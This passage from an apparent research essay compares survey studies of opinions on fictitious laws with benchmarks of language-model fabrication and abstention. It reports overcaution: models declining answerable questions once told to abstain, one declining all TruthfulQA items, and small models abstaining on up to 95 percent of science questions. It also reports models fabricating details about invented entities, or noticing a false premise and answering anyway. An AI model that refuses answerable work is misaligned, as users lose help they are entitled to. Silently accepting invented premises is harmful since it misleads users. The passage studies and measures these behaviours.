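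Asking a model whether an entity exists is a fairer test of recognition than asking a question that assumes it does, because the model can say no without contradicting the user. The answer is still something the model communicates, so researchers cannot use it to observe the model's private judgment. GPT-OSS did well when asked whether entities existed but badly when it had to challenge the assumption that they did. Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed on invented entities even when there was no assumption to challenge. Conversational norms may excuse some of GPT-OSS's behavior, but they do little to excuse Gemini's.

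A researcher could ask "Is there a federal law called the Federal Lantern Act?" in one conversation and "In what year did Congress pass the Federal Lantern Act?" in another. The conversations have to be separate because the first question would raise the possibility that the act is invented. Survey researchers avoid the same problem with a split ballot. A model without memory between conversations can answer both versions, so the researcher can compare its two answers for each name.

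Questions about the real laws should also use both wordings, to catch a model that says "no" whenever someone asks whether a law exists. Reports should give the two rates separately, because an average of 4 and 73 percent would not describe how GPT-OSS responds to either a neutral question or a misleading one.

### Nonsense questions and BullshitBench

People were testing language models with false premises well before PhantomBench. In July 2022, the programmer Simon Willison wrote about complaints that OpenAI's GPT-3 gave realistic-sounding answers to nonsense questions. In *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*, he passed on another user's remedy, which was to tell the model beforehand to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Questions with false premises also arise outside research. About a quarter of the questions in *CREPE*, a collection taken from Reddit posts, contained a false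 presupposition.

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench is a more recent and more difficult test. *BullshitBench v2*, which Gostev publishes on GitHub as petergpt, has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use real terminology and look legitimate, but they make no sense. Gostev wrote them using 13 techniques. One uses a plausible but nonexistent framework, which is close to an invented item. Another applies a real mechanism where it doesn't belong, so a question can be nonsense even if every name in it is real. The overall score is therefore not a false-alarm rate for invented names.

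Three language models grade whether each reply clearly rejected the question, noticed a problem but still went along with the premise, or accepted the nonsense. According to Arena, a platform that compares AI models, the share of clear rejections across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting ranged from 2 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 91 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best results for OpenAI and Google were both 48 percent, from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. All these models have since had successors, so the figures describe early 2026.

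The ranking depends on how strictly success is defined. GPT-5.5's chat version, which Gostev added in May 2026, clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. Its score would be 34 percent if only clear rejections count and 73 percent if partial challenges also count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also one of the three graders and could favor its own replies, although the other two graders come from OpenAI and Google. Arena reports that the graders agree about 80 percent of the time.

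More reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it made the results worse. Arena suggests that training for reasoning rewards a model for solving whatever problem it receives, so the model uses the extra reasoning to build an answer instead of checking whether the question makes sense. It also concludes that companies can train models to detect nonsense, since Anthropic's models improved greatly within a few generations. That seems likely, but comparing finished models from different companies can't show which part of the training caused the difference.

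BullshitBench has no neutral version of its questions, so it cannot separate failing to notice nonsense from noticing it and playing along. The blogger Ashita Orbis criticizes it on these grounds in *BullshitBench v2*, which draws on 8,000 replies and argues that the benchmark mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a style of response because it rewards clear refusals. A companion post, *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, estimates that in about 6 percent of the replies marked as accepting nonsense, the text shows that the model had noticed the invented premise and chosen to help anyway.

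This is one blogger's analysis, and 6 percent is too small to overturn the ranking. But that figure counts only replies in which the model stated its doubts. It misses cases where the model wrote nothing about the premise but would have rejected it if asked directly. GPT-OSS's results on PhantomBench suggest that these cases could be much more common for some models. Asking a neutral question about each premise in a separate conversation would show how common they are.

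The best reply is also open to reasonable disagreement. If a user asks how to apply an invented accounting framework to a real company, a model could refuse, or it could say that it doesn't recognize the framework and offer a standard method instead. The second reply may be more useful, but if the model leaves out the warning, the user will go on believing the framework is real.

### Courtesy in interviews and rewards in training

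The pressure to answer in an interview is social. Converse thought that people without opinions answered partly to follow the rules of the interview and partly to avoid looking ignorant. The respondent has agreed to take part, the interviewer is waiting, and "I don't know" can feel like a failure to cooperate. Because this pressure arises during the conversation, researchers can reduce it by changing what the interviewer says.

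A language model's tendency to answer comes from its training, and the test results can be explained without assuming that the model feels embarrassed. Models first learn from text in which most questions concern real things. Developers then usually adjust them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate replies, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to produce replies that the second model rates highly. If raters prefer a full answer to an admission of ignorance, the model will learn to give full answers. Automatic tests that give no credit for "I don't know" may have the same effect. Jung and Gonen cite earlier work in which models optimized for helpfulness refused less often even when a question had no answer.

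A neutral question may stop a model from fabricating an answer on that occasion, but the model keeps its trained tendency to fabricate when the next user asks a misleading question. To remove that tendency, developers would have to change what training rewards. In a survey, however, a better question removes some of the cause, because the interviewer was creating the pressure to answer.

The pressure on people to answer may also affect how models are trained. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some of the ratings used in RLHF are nonattitudes. A rater has to score a reply even if it is a routine greeting that gives no basis for a preference. Developers then treat the score as a human value. Ghafouri and colleagues draw directly on Converse and argue that researchers should check whether a rating reflects any preference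 before deciding how to combine it with others.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing collections, PRISM and PluriHarms. After they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority judgment on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of raters will change some close majorities, but they also found that the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, so adding more raters of the same kind would not cancel it out.

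Not all inconsistent ratings come from people without opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish nonattitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot and from faults in the rating task. Two people may also rate "helpfulness" differently because one takes it to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive, though each could be consistent. The researchers accept that many ratings are sound, particularly when one reply is clearly better, and they do not want developers to abandon RLHF.

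Their evidence concerns judgments of values and harm, so it doesn't establish that raters taught models to invent train crashes, but it does make one way this could happen plausible. A rater comparing two replies about an obscure event may have no idea which is right but still have to choose. If the rater picks the reply with a date and a place because it looks more complete, training on that forced choice encourages the model to supply dates and places. Developers could test this by giving raters pairs of replies about invented events, one fabricated and one abstaining, and letting a random half of the raters answer that they cannot tell.

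## Offering a way to say "I don't know"

Some respondents in the experiments on fictitious acts had a filter, an explicit way to say "I don't know", as does a rater who may answer "I cannot tell". Filters sharply reduce the number of people who give opinions on things that do not exist. They also reduce the number of answers about real things, and survey researchers disagree about whether those lost answers were worth having. Tests of language models raise the same problem, because an instruction that stops a model from giving a date for an invented law may also stop it from giving one for a real law.

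### Three forms of the question

A questioner can omit a "don't know" option, include it among the choices, or ask first whether the respondent can answer. The table shows each form for the invented Federal Lantern Act.

| Form | Asking a survey respondent | Asking a language model |
|---|---|---|
| No option offered | "Do you favor or oppose the Federal Lantern Act?" | "In what year did Congress pass the Federal Lantern Act?" |
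| Option added | "Do you favor the Federal Lantern Act, oppose it, or have no opinion?" | The same question, followed by "If you do not know, say so" |
| Separate prior question | "Do you have an opinion on the Federal Lantern Act or not?" Only those who say yes then hear "Do you favor or oppose it?" | "Do you know of a federal law called the Federal Lantern Act?" Only a yes leads to the question about the year |

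When a question doesn't offer "don't know" as an option, people can still volunteer it, but they have to think of it themselves. Adding "no opinion" to the choices makes it as easy to pick as any other answer. Asking first, in a separate question, whether people have an opinion usually has the largest effect, because everyone must decide that before choosing a side.

The prior question can ask about opinion or knowledge, and the choice affects how many people it screens out. Smith cites a Gallup poll from the 1970s in which 96 percent of Americans had an opinion on the importance of a balanced federal budget, but 25 percent did not know whether the budget was balanced and another 8 percent wrongly thought it was. Asking first whether people had an opinion would have screened out almost no one, while asking whether they knew if the budget was balanced would have screened out about a quarter.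 A question about knowledge is the natural choice for a model that has to supply facts.

In the American studies of 1980, a filter cut the share of people who took a side on a fictitious or obscure act from about a third to about a tenth. People also answer real questions less often when they are offered "don't know". Smith reports that an explicit offer typically adds 20 to 25 percentage points to the share who choose it. In 1978 the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the question did not mention "don't know", 4.7 percent gave that answer, compared with 22.4 percent when it did.

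A filter therefore lowers the share of respondents who give an opinion by roughly 20 points, whether the issue is invented or real. Every answer it removes on an invented act is a pseudo-opinion, but some of the answers it removes on a real question may be genuine opinions, and we can't tell how many from the size of the drop.

### The middle answer as a weak filter

Sturgis and Smith interpret the middle option on their British card, "neither support nor oppose", as a weak filter, because it let people avoid taking a side without admitting ignorance.

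A middle answer looks like an opinion in the data. An analyst who scores the card from 1 to 5 gives a 3 both to a person with no opinion and to one who has studied the bill and is evenly balanced. Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Patten Smith later asked people who had chosen the middle option on real issues why they had done so, and reported in 2014 that the vast majority had no opinion and had used the middle answer to save face. Researchers who want to count nonattitudes should therefore offer "don't know" as well as a middle option, or ask the same follow-up question.

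### The case against filters

Jon Krosnick and colleagues made the best-known case against filters in 2002, using nine experiments in three household surveys. They started from the idea that answering an attitude question takes effort, because respondents have to understand the question, recall what they think and fit it to the available answers. Some people with real opinions may choose "no opinion" to avoid that effort.

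In the experiments, people chose "no opinion" more often when the question came late in the interview and when they had put little effort into answering. Fatigue explains this better than ignorance does, since a question's position in the interview doesn't change what people know about the issue. Respondents also chose it more often when they answered in secret rather than aloud. Krosnick and colleagues thought that secrecy made people less careful, but it may also have made ignorance easier to admit.

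Krosnick and colleagues also compared the quality of the answers. If offering "I don't know" removes mostly meaningless answers, the remaining answers should be more consistent over time and should change more sensibly when researchers deliberately change the question. But people who weren't offered that option gave answers that were no worse on either measure. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering it may not improve the data and may prevent researchers from measuring some real opinions.

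Another reason for caution, according to Smith, is that many "don't know" answers hide ambivalence. Someone who sees strong arguments on both sides of a real issue may say "don't know" because they can't decide. Researchers who treat this answer as evidence that the person has never thought about the issue would be wrong, because the person has thought about it enough to see both sides.

Neither objection applies much to a wholly invented act. No respondent has a considered opinion on the Federal Lantern Act but is too tired to report it, and none has spent years torn over it. A study that uses only invented items will therefore always make filters look good, because their drawbacks appear only with real items.

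### The dispute over knowledge quizzes

Political scientists had a similar argument about quizzes of the public's political knowledge. In 2001 Jeffery Mondak and Belinda Davis objected to the usual practice of encouraging people to say "don't know" and then counting that answer as wrong. Some people guess when they are unsure and others don't, so two people with the same partial knowledge can get different scores. Mondak and Davis proposed discouraging "don't know" answers, and argued that the results would then show that the public knew more than the usual quizzes suggested.

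In an experiment published in 2008, Patrick Sturgis, Nick Allum and Patten Smith asked people who had said "don't know" for their best guess, and the guesses were no better than chance. Robert Luskin and John Bullock reported similar results in 2011 from experiments in two national surveys. When they discouraged "don't know" on multiple-choice questions, the number of correct answers rose a lot, but mostly through luck. On open questions, where people had to supply their own answers, the increase was genuine but small.

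Lucky guesses can easily look like knowledge. Suppose 40 out of 100 people would say "don't know" to a question with four possible answers. If the researchers remove that option and all 40 guess at random, about ten of them will be right without knowing the answer.

These results do not contradict Krosnick and colleagues. A tired person may skip the work of forming an opinion, yet be quite accurate in saying that they do not know who the chief justice is. Tests that ask models for facts are more like the quizzes than opinion surveys. The quiz results suggest that researchers should use open questions to find out whether a model that abstains could have answered, because a random guess at a year is rarely correct.

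### Giving a model permission in the instructions

The simplest filter for a language model is a sentence in the prompt. For *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 simulated patient cases, each containing one invented test, sign or illness. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives the example of a lab test called "serum neurostatin". The researchers counted a reply as a failure if it elaborated on the invented detail.

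The average failure rate across six models was 66 percent with ordinary settings and 44 percent when the prompt told them to use only validated medical information and to acknowledge uncertainty. GPT-4o, the best of the six, went from 53 to 23 percent. Reducing the randomness of the models' replies made no significant difference. Because every case contained something made up, the experiment could not show whether the prompt also made models more likely to reject real tests that few doctors order.

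*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, and included answerable questions. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini no longer answered any of the questions they should have declined, but they also declined 10 percent of the answerable ones. The researchers then gave both models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions, without any supporting text, and both declined all 100. This counted as a perfect result because the test required evidence for every answer. However, the questions have known answers, so someone who wanted to know them would have found both models useless.

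*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of the subject. It combines 20 collections of questions, with more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. Some of these rest on false premises or have no known answer, and others leave out essential information. For example, a user may ask how much of a drug to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The collections also include answerable questions.

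The researchers wrote a system prompt, a set of instructions that a model receives before the user's message, describing when the model should abstain. Both standard and reasoning models then abstained more often when they should, and precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, did not fall significantly. This is encouraging, but precision does not directly measure over-abstention. If a test contains far more bad questions than good ones, a model can decline many good questions and still have high precision.

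Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can solve the underlying problem. They compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from, and the reasoning versions were on average 24 percent worse at abstaining. Their reasoning text often expressed uncertainty, but the final answer was definite anyway. A filter may still help in such cases, because the model only has to carry the doubt from its reasoning into its answer. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

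### Adding "unknown" to the choices

A multiple-choice test can include "unknown" among the answers. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added this option to questions that all had a correct answer. Two of their question sets, FLD and FOLIO, give premises and ask whether a conclusion is true or false. The others, including MMLU's exam questions, offer four choices. The table shows the results in percent.

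| Model | Questions | Correct without "Unknown" | Correct with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| | FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 |
| | MMLU | 89.2 | 88.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 |
| | FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 |
| | MMLU | 76.1 | 75.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 |
| | FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 |
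| | MMLU | 90.1 | 90.1 | 1.8 |

Adding an "Unknown" choice reduced accuracy on the true/false questions by an average of 19.8 points but had little effect on the four-choice questions. When the researchers removed "Unknown" and repeated the questions that models had skipped, the models got about 66 percent right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer these questions but declined because "Unknown" was available.

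As in the dispute over knowledge quizzes, some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of true/false questions and guesses the rest, it will get *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of them right. For this to equal 0.66, *k* has to be 0.32. On this simple assumption, the models knew the answers to about a third of the questions they had skipped and guessed the rest. The extra option did suppress some knowledge, but the models had good reason to be unsure about most of the questions they skipped.

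Adding "unknown" as a choice also changes what a logic question requires. A model choosing only between "true" and "false" can pick whichever seems likelier, but with "unknown" available it must also check whether the premises settle the matter. This may be why the effect was so much smaller on exam questions.

Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with random words such as "Cerulean", and models chose these almost as often. They argue that models have learned to imitate abstention without being uncertain. But one model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, which suggests that it had inferred the likely meaning of a third option in a true/false test. Similarly, Strack's students used the previous question to interpret a nonexistent educational contribution.

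*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers evidence that abstention is more than a reaction to an extra option. The researchers gave models 1,000 four-choice questions with a fifth choice for abstaining, and warned that some might have no correct answer, although all of them did. They then described the chance of abstaining as

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C·Conf + β_D·Diff)

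where Conf is the model's confidence, Diff is the difficulty of the question, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. From this they calculated the confidence level at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. As the title says, they conclude that confidence affects the decision. This is compatible with Ling's results. An extra option could raise β₀, so that the model abstains more on everything, while confidence still determines which questions it skips first.

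Training can break this link. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) studied small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. After examples of refusals were added to their training data, the models chose an offered abstention option on up to 95 percent of science questions, although abstaining was never correct. When the test did not offer that option, they answered as accurately as before. Their performance would have looked excellent on a test that used only invented items and offered an "unknown" choice.

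Other models use the option little or not at all. In *MedHallu*, a 2025 test, models judge whether an answer to a medical question is a hallucination and may reply "not sure". The paper reports that when the prompt also supplied relevant medical knowledge, GPT-4o-mini said yes or no every time and Qwen2.5-7B did so 74.6 percent of the time. That knowledge justified some of this confidence, but if a model never chooses "not sure", offering the option tells us nothing about its uncertainty.

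The wording of the permission to abstain may also matter. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) distinguishes "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" from "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN". These instructions differ because a model can be unsure about a question that has a valid answer, or sure that a question has none. "If you do not know this law, say so" is probably the fairest wording for an invented law, because it does not reveal that the law may be fake.

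### Asking first whether the model knows the name

Asking first, in a separate question, whether a term exists should work best for models that can recognize an invented name but still answer questions about it as if it were real. In PhantomBench, GPT-OSS 20B supplied places at a rate of 72.7 percent, but it accepted only 4.1 percent of terms when asked directly whether they existed. As a rough estimate, asking about a term's place only after the model had said that the term existed would lower the rate of supplying places to at most 4.1 percent.

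The same filter would be much less effective for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's rate for invented entities was 36.2 percent, and up to 29.3 percent could still get through. Both estimates assume that the model answers the prior question as it did when Jung and Gonen asked that question on its own. Saying yes first may also make a model more likely to supply details consistent with that answer.

The filter also screens out every real name that a model fails to recognize. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so some of their apparent skill was a general tendency to abstain. A useful filter question would screen out most of the invented laws but let through the Federal Reserve Act and, ideally, the Federal Seed Act.

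Even a successful abstention may contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found that 23 also made specific claims about related things. In 11 of those 23, some of the information was false or about something that did not exist. A model asked only for a yes or no has less opportunity to add such claims.

### Formats that leave no room to decline

Researchers often require a model to answer with a number or a single letter because such answers are easy to process. If the format has no code for "I don't know", the model can either supply an answer or break the format.

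*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political opinion with ten models. The models had to rate their support on real issues, such as fracking and tax cuts, as a number. Many models gave no usable number. The researchers dropped a model from a study if more than 10 percent of its answers were missing in any condition, and only three models remained in all four studies.

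How often the models failed to answer depended on what else was in the prompt. In a study of oil drilling and immigration, six models often failed to answer when the prompt gave no arguments or party positions. In a study of an energy law, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 often failed to answer when the prompt gave them no particular motivation. Claude 3 Haiku did so only when the prompt said it would have to justify a party affiliation.

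Not all of these should count as "don't know". Some models replied that an AI has no opinions on such matters, which reflects a policy about opinions, not whether they recognized the term "fracking". Reasoning models may also have run out of space, since the researchers had to double their length limit after early tests. A test of invented items needs to record refusals on principle, admissions of ignorance and technical failures separately.

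Even an empty answer can be hard to interpret. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, had GPT-4o-mini play survey respondents and list their political activities on social media. In 131 of 324 cases the model returned an empty list, although "None of the above" was available. Doudkin compared this format with one that asked for probabilities. The probability format came closer to the real survey, by 4.70 points if the empty lists counted as empty and by 1.57 points if they counted as "None of the above".

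The length of the requested answer may also affect how often models abstain. *HalluHard* (2026) reports far more abstention on short questions, including ones about very obscure or fabricated facts, than on requests for long open-ended answers. The short and long tasks used different questions, so length may not be the only cause. Length could still matter because "I don't know" is a complete reply to a question about a year, whereas a model asked for a long article has many other things it can write.

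### Running both versions side by side

Since the option changes the result so much, testing only one version of the prompt can give a misleading ranking of models. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the medical experiment with GPT-5. Without a warning, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent for GPT-4o. With the warning, it did so in 7.67 percent, compared with 23 percent for GPT-4o. On these results, GPT-4o would be the better choice for a doctor who types in a case without the warning, but GPT-5 would be better for a hospital that adds it to every prompt.

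The fabrication rate without an "I don't know" option estimates how often a model fabricates when users don't invite it to admit ignorance, as most probably don't. The rate with the option shows how many fabrications remain after the simplest remedy. If a fabrication disappears, the model was able to abstain on that name and needed only the option. If it remains, the model may have failed to recognize that the name was unfamiliar, or it may have ignored the option. Asking directly whether the thing exists can help to tell which.

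Both versions should include real items, which gives four rates. A good filter greatly reduces answers about invented laws and barely affects correct answers about real ones. If both fall by the same amount, the filter has only made the model answer less often. Researchers should also avoid merging the rates into one score too early. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), for example, gives half a point for "Uncertain" in its overall accuracy, so a model that always chose it would score 50 percent. The paper also reports the share of uncertain answers separately, which would reveal such a model.

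Schuman and Presser used the word "floaters" for people who give an opinion when there is no filter and say "don't know" when there is one. A split-ballot experiment can show roughly how many floaters there are but can't identify them. Researchers can rarely compare a survey respondent's answers to both versions, but they can ask a model both, list exactly which names get a "don't know" only when there is a filter, and look for what those names have in common.

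However, some names will switch between a refusal and an answer by chance. Rath ran unmodified models twice on the same questions about people, changing only the random seed. For the least stable model, 27 percent of the refusals in one run became stereotyped answers in the other, compared with less than 1 percent for the two most stable models. Researchers should therefore run each version several times and attribute a change to the filter only if it exceeds the difference between two runs of the same version.

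## Agreement bias and other habits of answering

Some people tend to agree with a statement almost regardless of its content, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, give the example of someone who agrees both that individuals are mainly to blame for crime and that social conditions are mainly to blame.

When an issue is real, people's answers are influenced by what they know and think about it as well as by the habit of agreeing. Nobody knows anything about an invented law, so the form of the question can decide the answer. In some experiments, researchers showed people no statement at all and asked them to guess whether an experimenter was thinking of "agree" or "disagree". People guessed "agree" much more often.

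Smith thinks some respondents answer questions about fictitious issues without regard to the subject. Citing a 1970 study by Kolson and Green, he says a tendency to reply positively and a wish to play safe influence such answers. He doesn't say how common either was, and he attributes many other answers to guesses about what the name means. Acquiescence therefore probably explains only some of the opinions people give on invented laws.

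### How strong the habit is in people

Krosnick and Presser report that, on average across ten studies, 52 percent of people agreed with an assertion, but only 42 percent disagreed with its opposite. If everyone had answered consistently, the two figures would have been equal. In seven other studies, 22 percent agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10 percent disagreed with both. Another eight studies compared agree/disagree questions with questions that offered both views, and 14 percent more people agreed with an assertion than chose the same view from the pair. Krosnick and Presser put the overall agreement bias at about 10 percent.

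Acquiescence bias could be larger for fictitious issues. People acquiesce most when a question is difficult or when they are tired, because, according to Krosnick and Presser, agreeing takes less effort than thinking. A question about an act that nobody has heard of is among the hardest to answer. But some people who would otherwise agree may say "don't know" instead.

Krosnick and Presser advise researchers to name the competing views instead of asking agree/disagree or yes/no questions. For example, "Should Congress keep the Federal Lantern Act or repeal it?" contains no statement for respondents who tend to agree to accept.

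### Estimating the habit from reversed statements

Researchers can also measure acquiescence with a split ballot. Suppose they ask a random half of the respondents whether they agree that "the Act should be repealed", and the other half whether they agree that "the Act should be kept". A share *q* of people agree with anything. The rest answer consistently, and a share *p* of them favor repeal. The two agreement rates are then

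a = q + (1 − q)p

b = q + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Adding them gives a + b = 1 + q, so

q = a + b − 1

If 62 percent agree with repealing the act and 58 percent agree with keeping it, *q* is 0.62 + 0.58 − 1 = 0.20, so a fifth of those who answered would have agreed with either statement. The rest are almost evenly divided, with 52.5 percent for repeal. A pollster who used only one statement would have reported a clear majority for or against repeal, depending on the statement.

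A negative result indicates a habit of disagreeing. If the agreement rates were 0.45 and 0.40, the formula would give 0.45 + 0.40 − 1 = −0.15, so at least 15 percent would have disagreed with both statements. When some people agree with both statements and others disagree with both, the formula gives the first group's share minus the second's. In the seven studies that counted each group separately, this difference was 22 − 10 = 12 percentage points.

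The rates must exclude people who said "don't know". If two thirds of the sample gave that answer, including them would lower the rates in the first example to about 0.21 and 0.19, and the formula would give a meaningless −0.60. Excluding them makes the estimate less precise. If a third of 1,000 respondents take a side, about 167 answer each version, and when the estimate is 20 percent, the true value could easily be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent.

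A low *q* doesn't show that people have real opinions either. People who answer at random agree with each version half the time, so they add nothing to *q*. The two statements must also be true opposites. "Kept" is a better opposite of "repealed" than "not repealed" is, because people make more mistakes with negations, as Krosnick and Presser point out.

### A model that always says "no"

The same reversal works for questions about existence. A researcher can ask "Is the Federal Lantern Act a real law?" in one conversation and "Is the Federal Lantern Act a made-up law?" in another. The table shows how a model that answers "no" to every question would perform.

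| Law | "Is it a real law?" | "Is it a made-up law?" |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Act (real) | No (wrong) | No (right) |
| Federal Lantern Act (invented) | No (right) | No (wrong) |

A model that answers "no" to every question gets half the answers right on a balanced test, the same as guessing at random. But a test that asks only whether invented laws are real would give it a perfect score, with a false-alarm rate of zero. Asking whether the laws are made up, or including a few real laws, would expose the problem. It is best to do both, because the words "made up" may raise suspicion. If a model says the Federal Reserve Act is made up, the wording has probably influenced its answer.

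A habit of saying "no" could partly explain why GPT-OSS 20B did so well on PhantomBench's existence questions. Asking the reversed question would help show how much of the result this habit explains.

### The first surveys of language models

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models, most of them versions of Llama 2, for five habits known from surveys. To test acquiescence, they rewrote 176 questions from the Pew Research Center. One original question asked whether the United States had become more united or more divided since the coronavirus outbreak. The rewritten question began "Wouldn't you agree" and asked only whether the country was more united. They also reversed the order of the options in 271 questions and sampled 50 answers to each version.

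None of the nine models matched the human pattern on all five habits. All nine also changed their answers significantly when the researchers added typos or scrambled letters, which hardly affect people. A shift toward "yes" in one of these models is therefore weak evidence of acquiescence, since a misspelled word might have changed its answers too.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 census questions to 43 models. All the models favored the answer labeled "A", even when "A" was not listed first. After averaging over different orders of the options, the researchers found that the answers of base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, were spread nearly evenly over the choices. These models' answers depended little on what the question was about, whereas most Americans say "no" when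 the census asks whether they have given birth in the past year.

Even though these questions were real, their form determined most of the answers. But the models are several generations old, and more recent results are less uniform.

### Whether models lean toward "yes" or "no"

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, thought that "wouldn't you agree" was a poor test because it is unclear what a "yes" means. He gave five models questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void, in five wordings. In English, the models gave the second answer 31 to 203 percent more often when it was the "no" to a yes/no question than when the question named both options. Braun concluded that the models favored the word "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

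The reversed-statement estimate gives a different result from the same data. Braun asked both "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", and a consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of them. The table shows the English results in percent. The last column uses unrounded shares.

| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | a + b − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
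| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 59 | +26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42 | 78 | +20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75 | 53 | +28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 92 | +30 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 57 | −2 |

On this measure, four of the five models leaned toward "yes", and GPT-4o hardly leaned at all. The baseline may explain why the two measures conflict. Braun's two-option question always listed first the answer that later became "yes". If the models favored first options, they chose that answer too often in the baseline, which would make any yes/no version look like a move toward "no". But the models may also have misread "disagree", which would make the estimate in the table unreliable.

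Studies of other tasks have found a lean toward "no". Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave models moral dilemmas and found that all except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when "no" meant choosing the opposite action. Cheung told 404 Media that this was surprising because humans do not show it. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean toward "no" on yes/no questions in every model it tested, though larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally answered more evenly. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models leaned strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no", so no single correction can suit all models.

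Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) report the result that matters most for invented items in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*. They sorted questions by whether a model knew the answer, had it wrong or lacked the relevant knowledge. They then asked each question both as a yes/no question and as a choice between two written-out answers with the same meanings. Any extra tendency to answer "no" in the yes/no version must come from the format.

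This extra lean toward "no" was strongest when the model lacked the knowledge. It appeared in 24 of 28 combinations of model and question set. Song and colleagues describe it as a shortcut that models take when they cannot answer a yes/no question. An invented name puts every model in that position. The shortcut would produce the right answer to "Is the Federal Lantern Act a real law?" but might produce the wrong one for an obscure real law.

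Offering "I don't know" generally reduced the lean toward "no", because more "no" answers than "yes" answers changed to "I don't know". It also removed some correct answers. Changing the format to "(A) Yes (B) No" usually reduced the lean too, except with Mistral 7B.

### Separating the word from its meaning

A model's "no" may reflect rejection of the statement, a bias toward the word "no", or a bias toward its position in the list. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes in 1.35 million trials with ten recent models and 20 moral dilemmas. Huang asked whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed it, reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and in other trials replaced the words with neutral labels. The study's basic measure equals a + b − 1.

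Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" came first, answering "no" to nearly every question, whether it was about approving or opposing. When "no" came first, the score was about −0.49, so the model favored both the word "no" and the option listed last. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary reversal test. With neutral labels, however, it strongly favored whichever answer affirmed the question (+0.42). In the yes/no version, a tendency to choose the word "no" may have canceled this out.

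These leans were largest on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided and disappeared where it had a firm view. Invented laws should therefore expose them especially well, although Huang did not test any.

Extended reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero. Song and colleagues, by contrast, had found that asking models to reason step by step usually strengthened the lean toward "no". Huang used newer models, many of them with built-in reasoning, and asked about morals rather than facts. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. Even among the newer models, reasoning did not always remove the bias. In Sonnet 4.6 it nearly removed the effect of position but not the effect of the word.

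### Leading questions and newer models

People often add "right?" when they want agreement. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested its effect on 106 models with 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. He asked about both options in each choice so that a model's preference could not affect the result.

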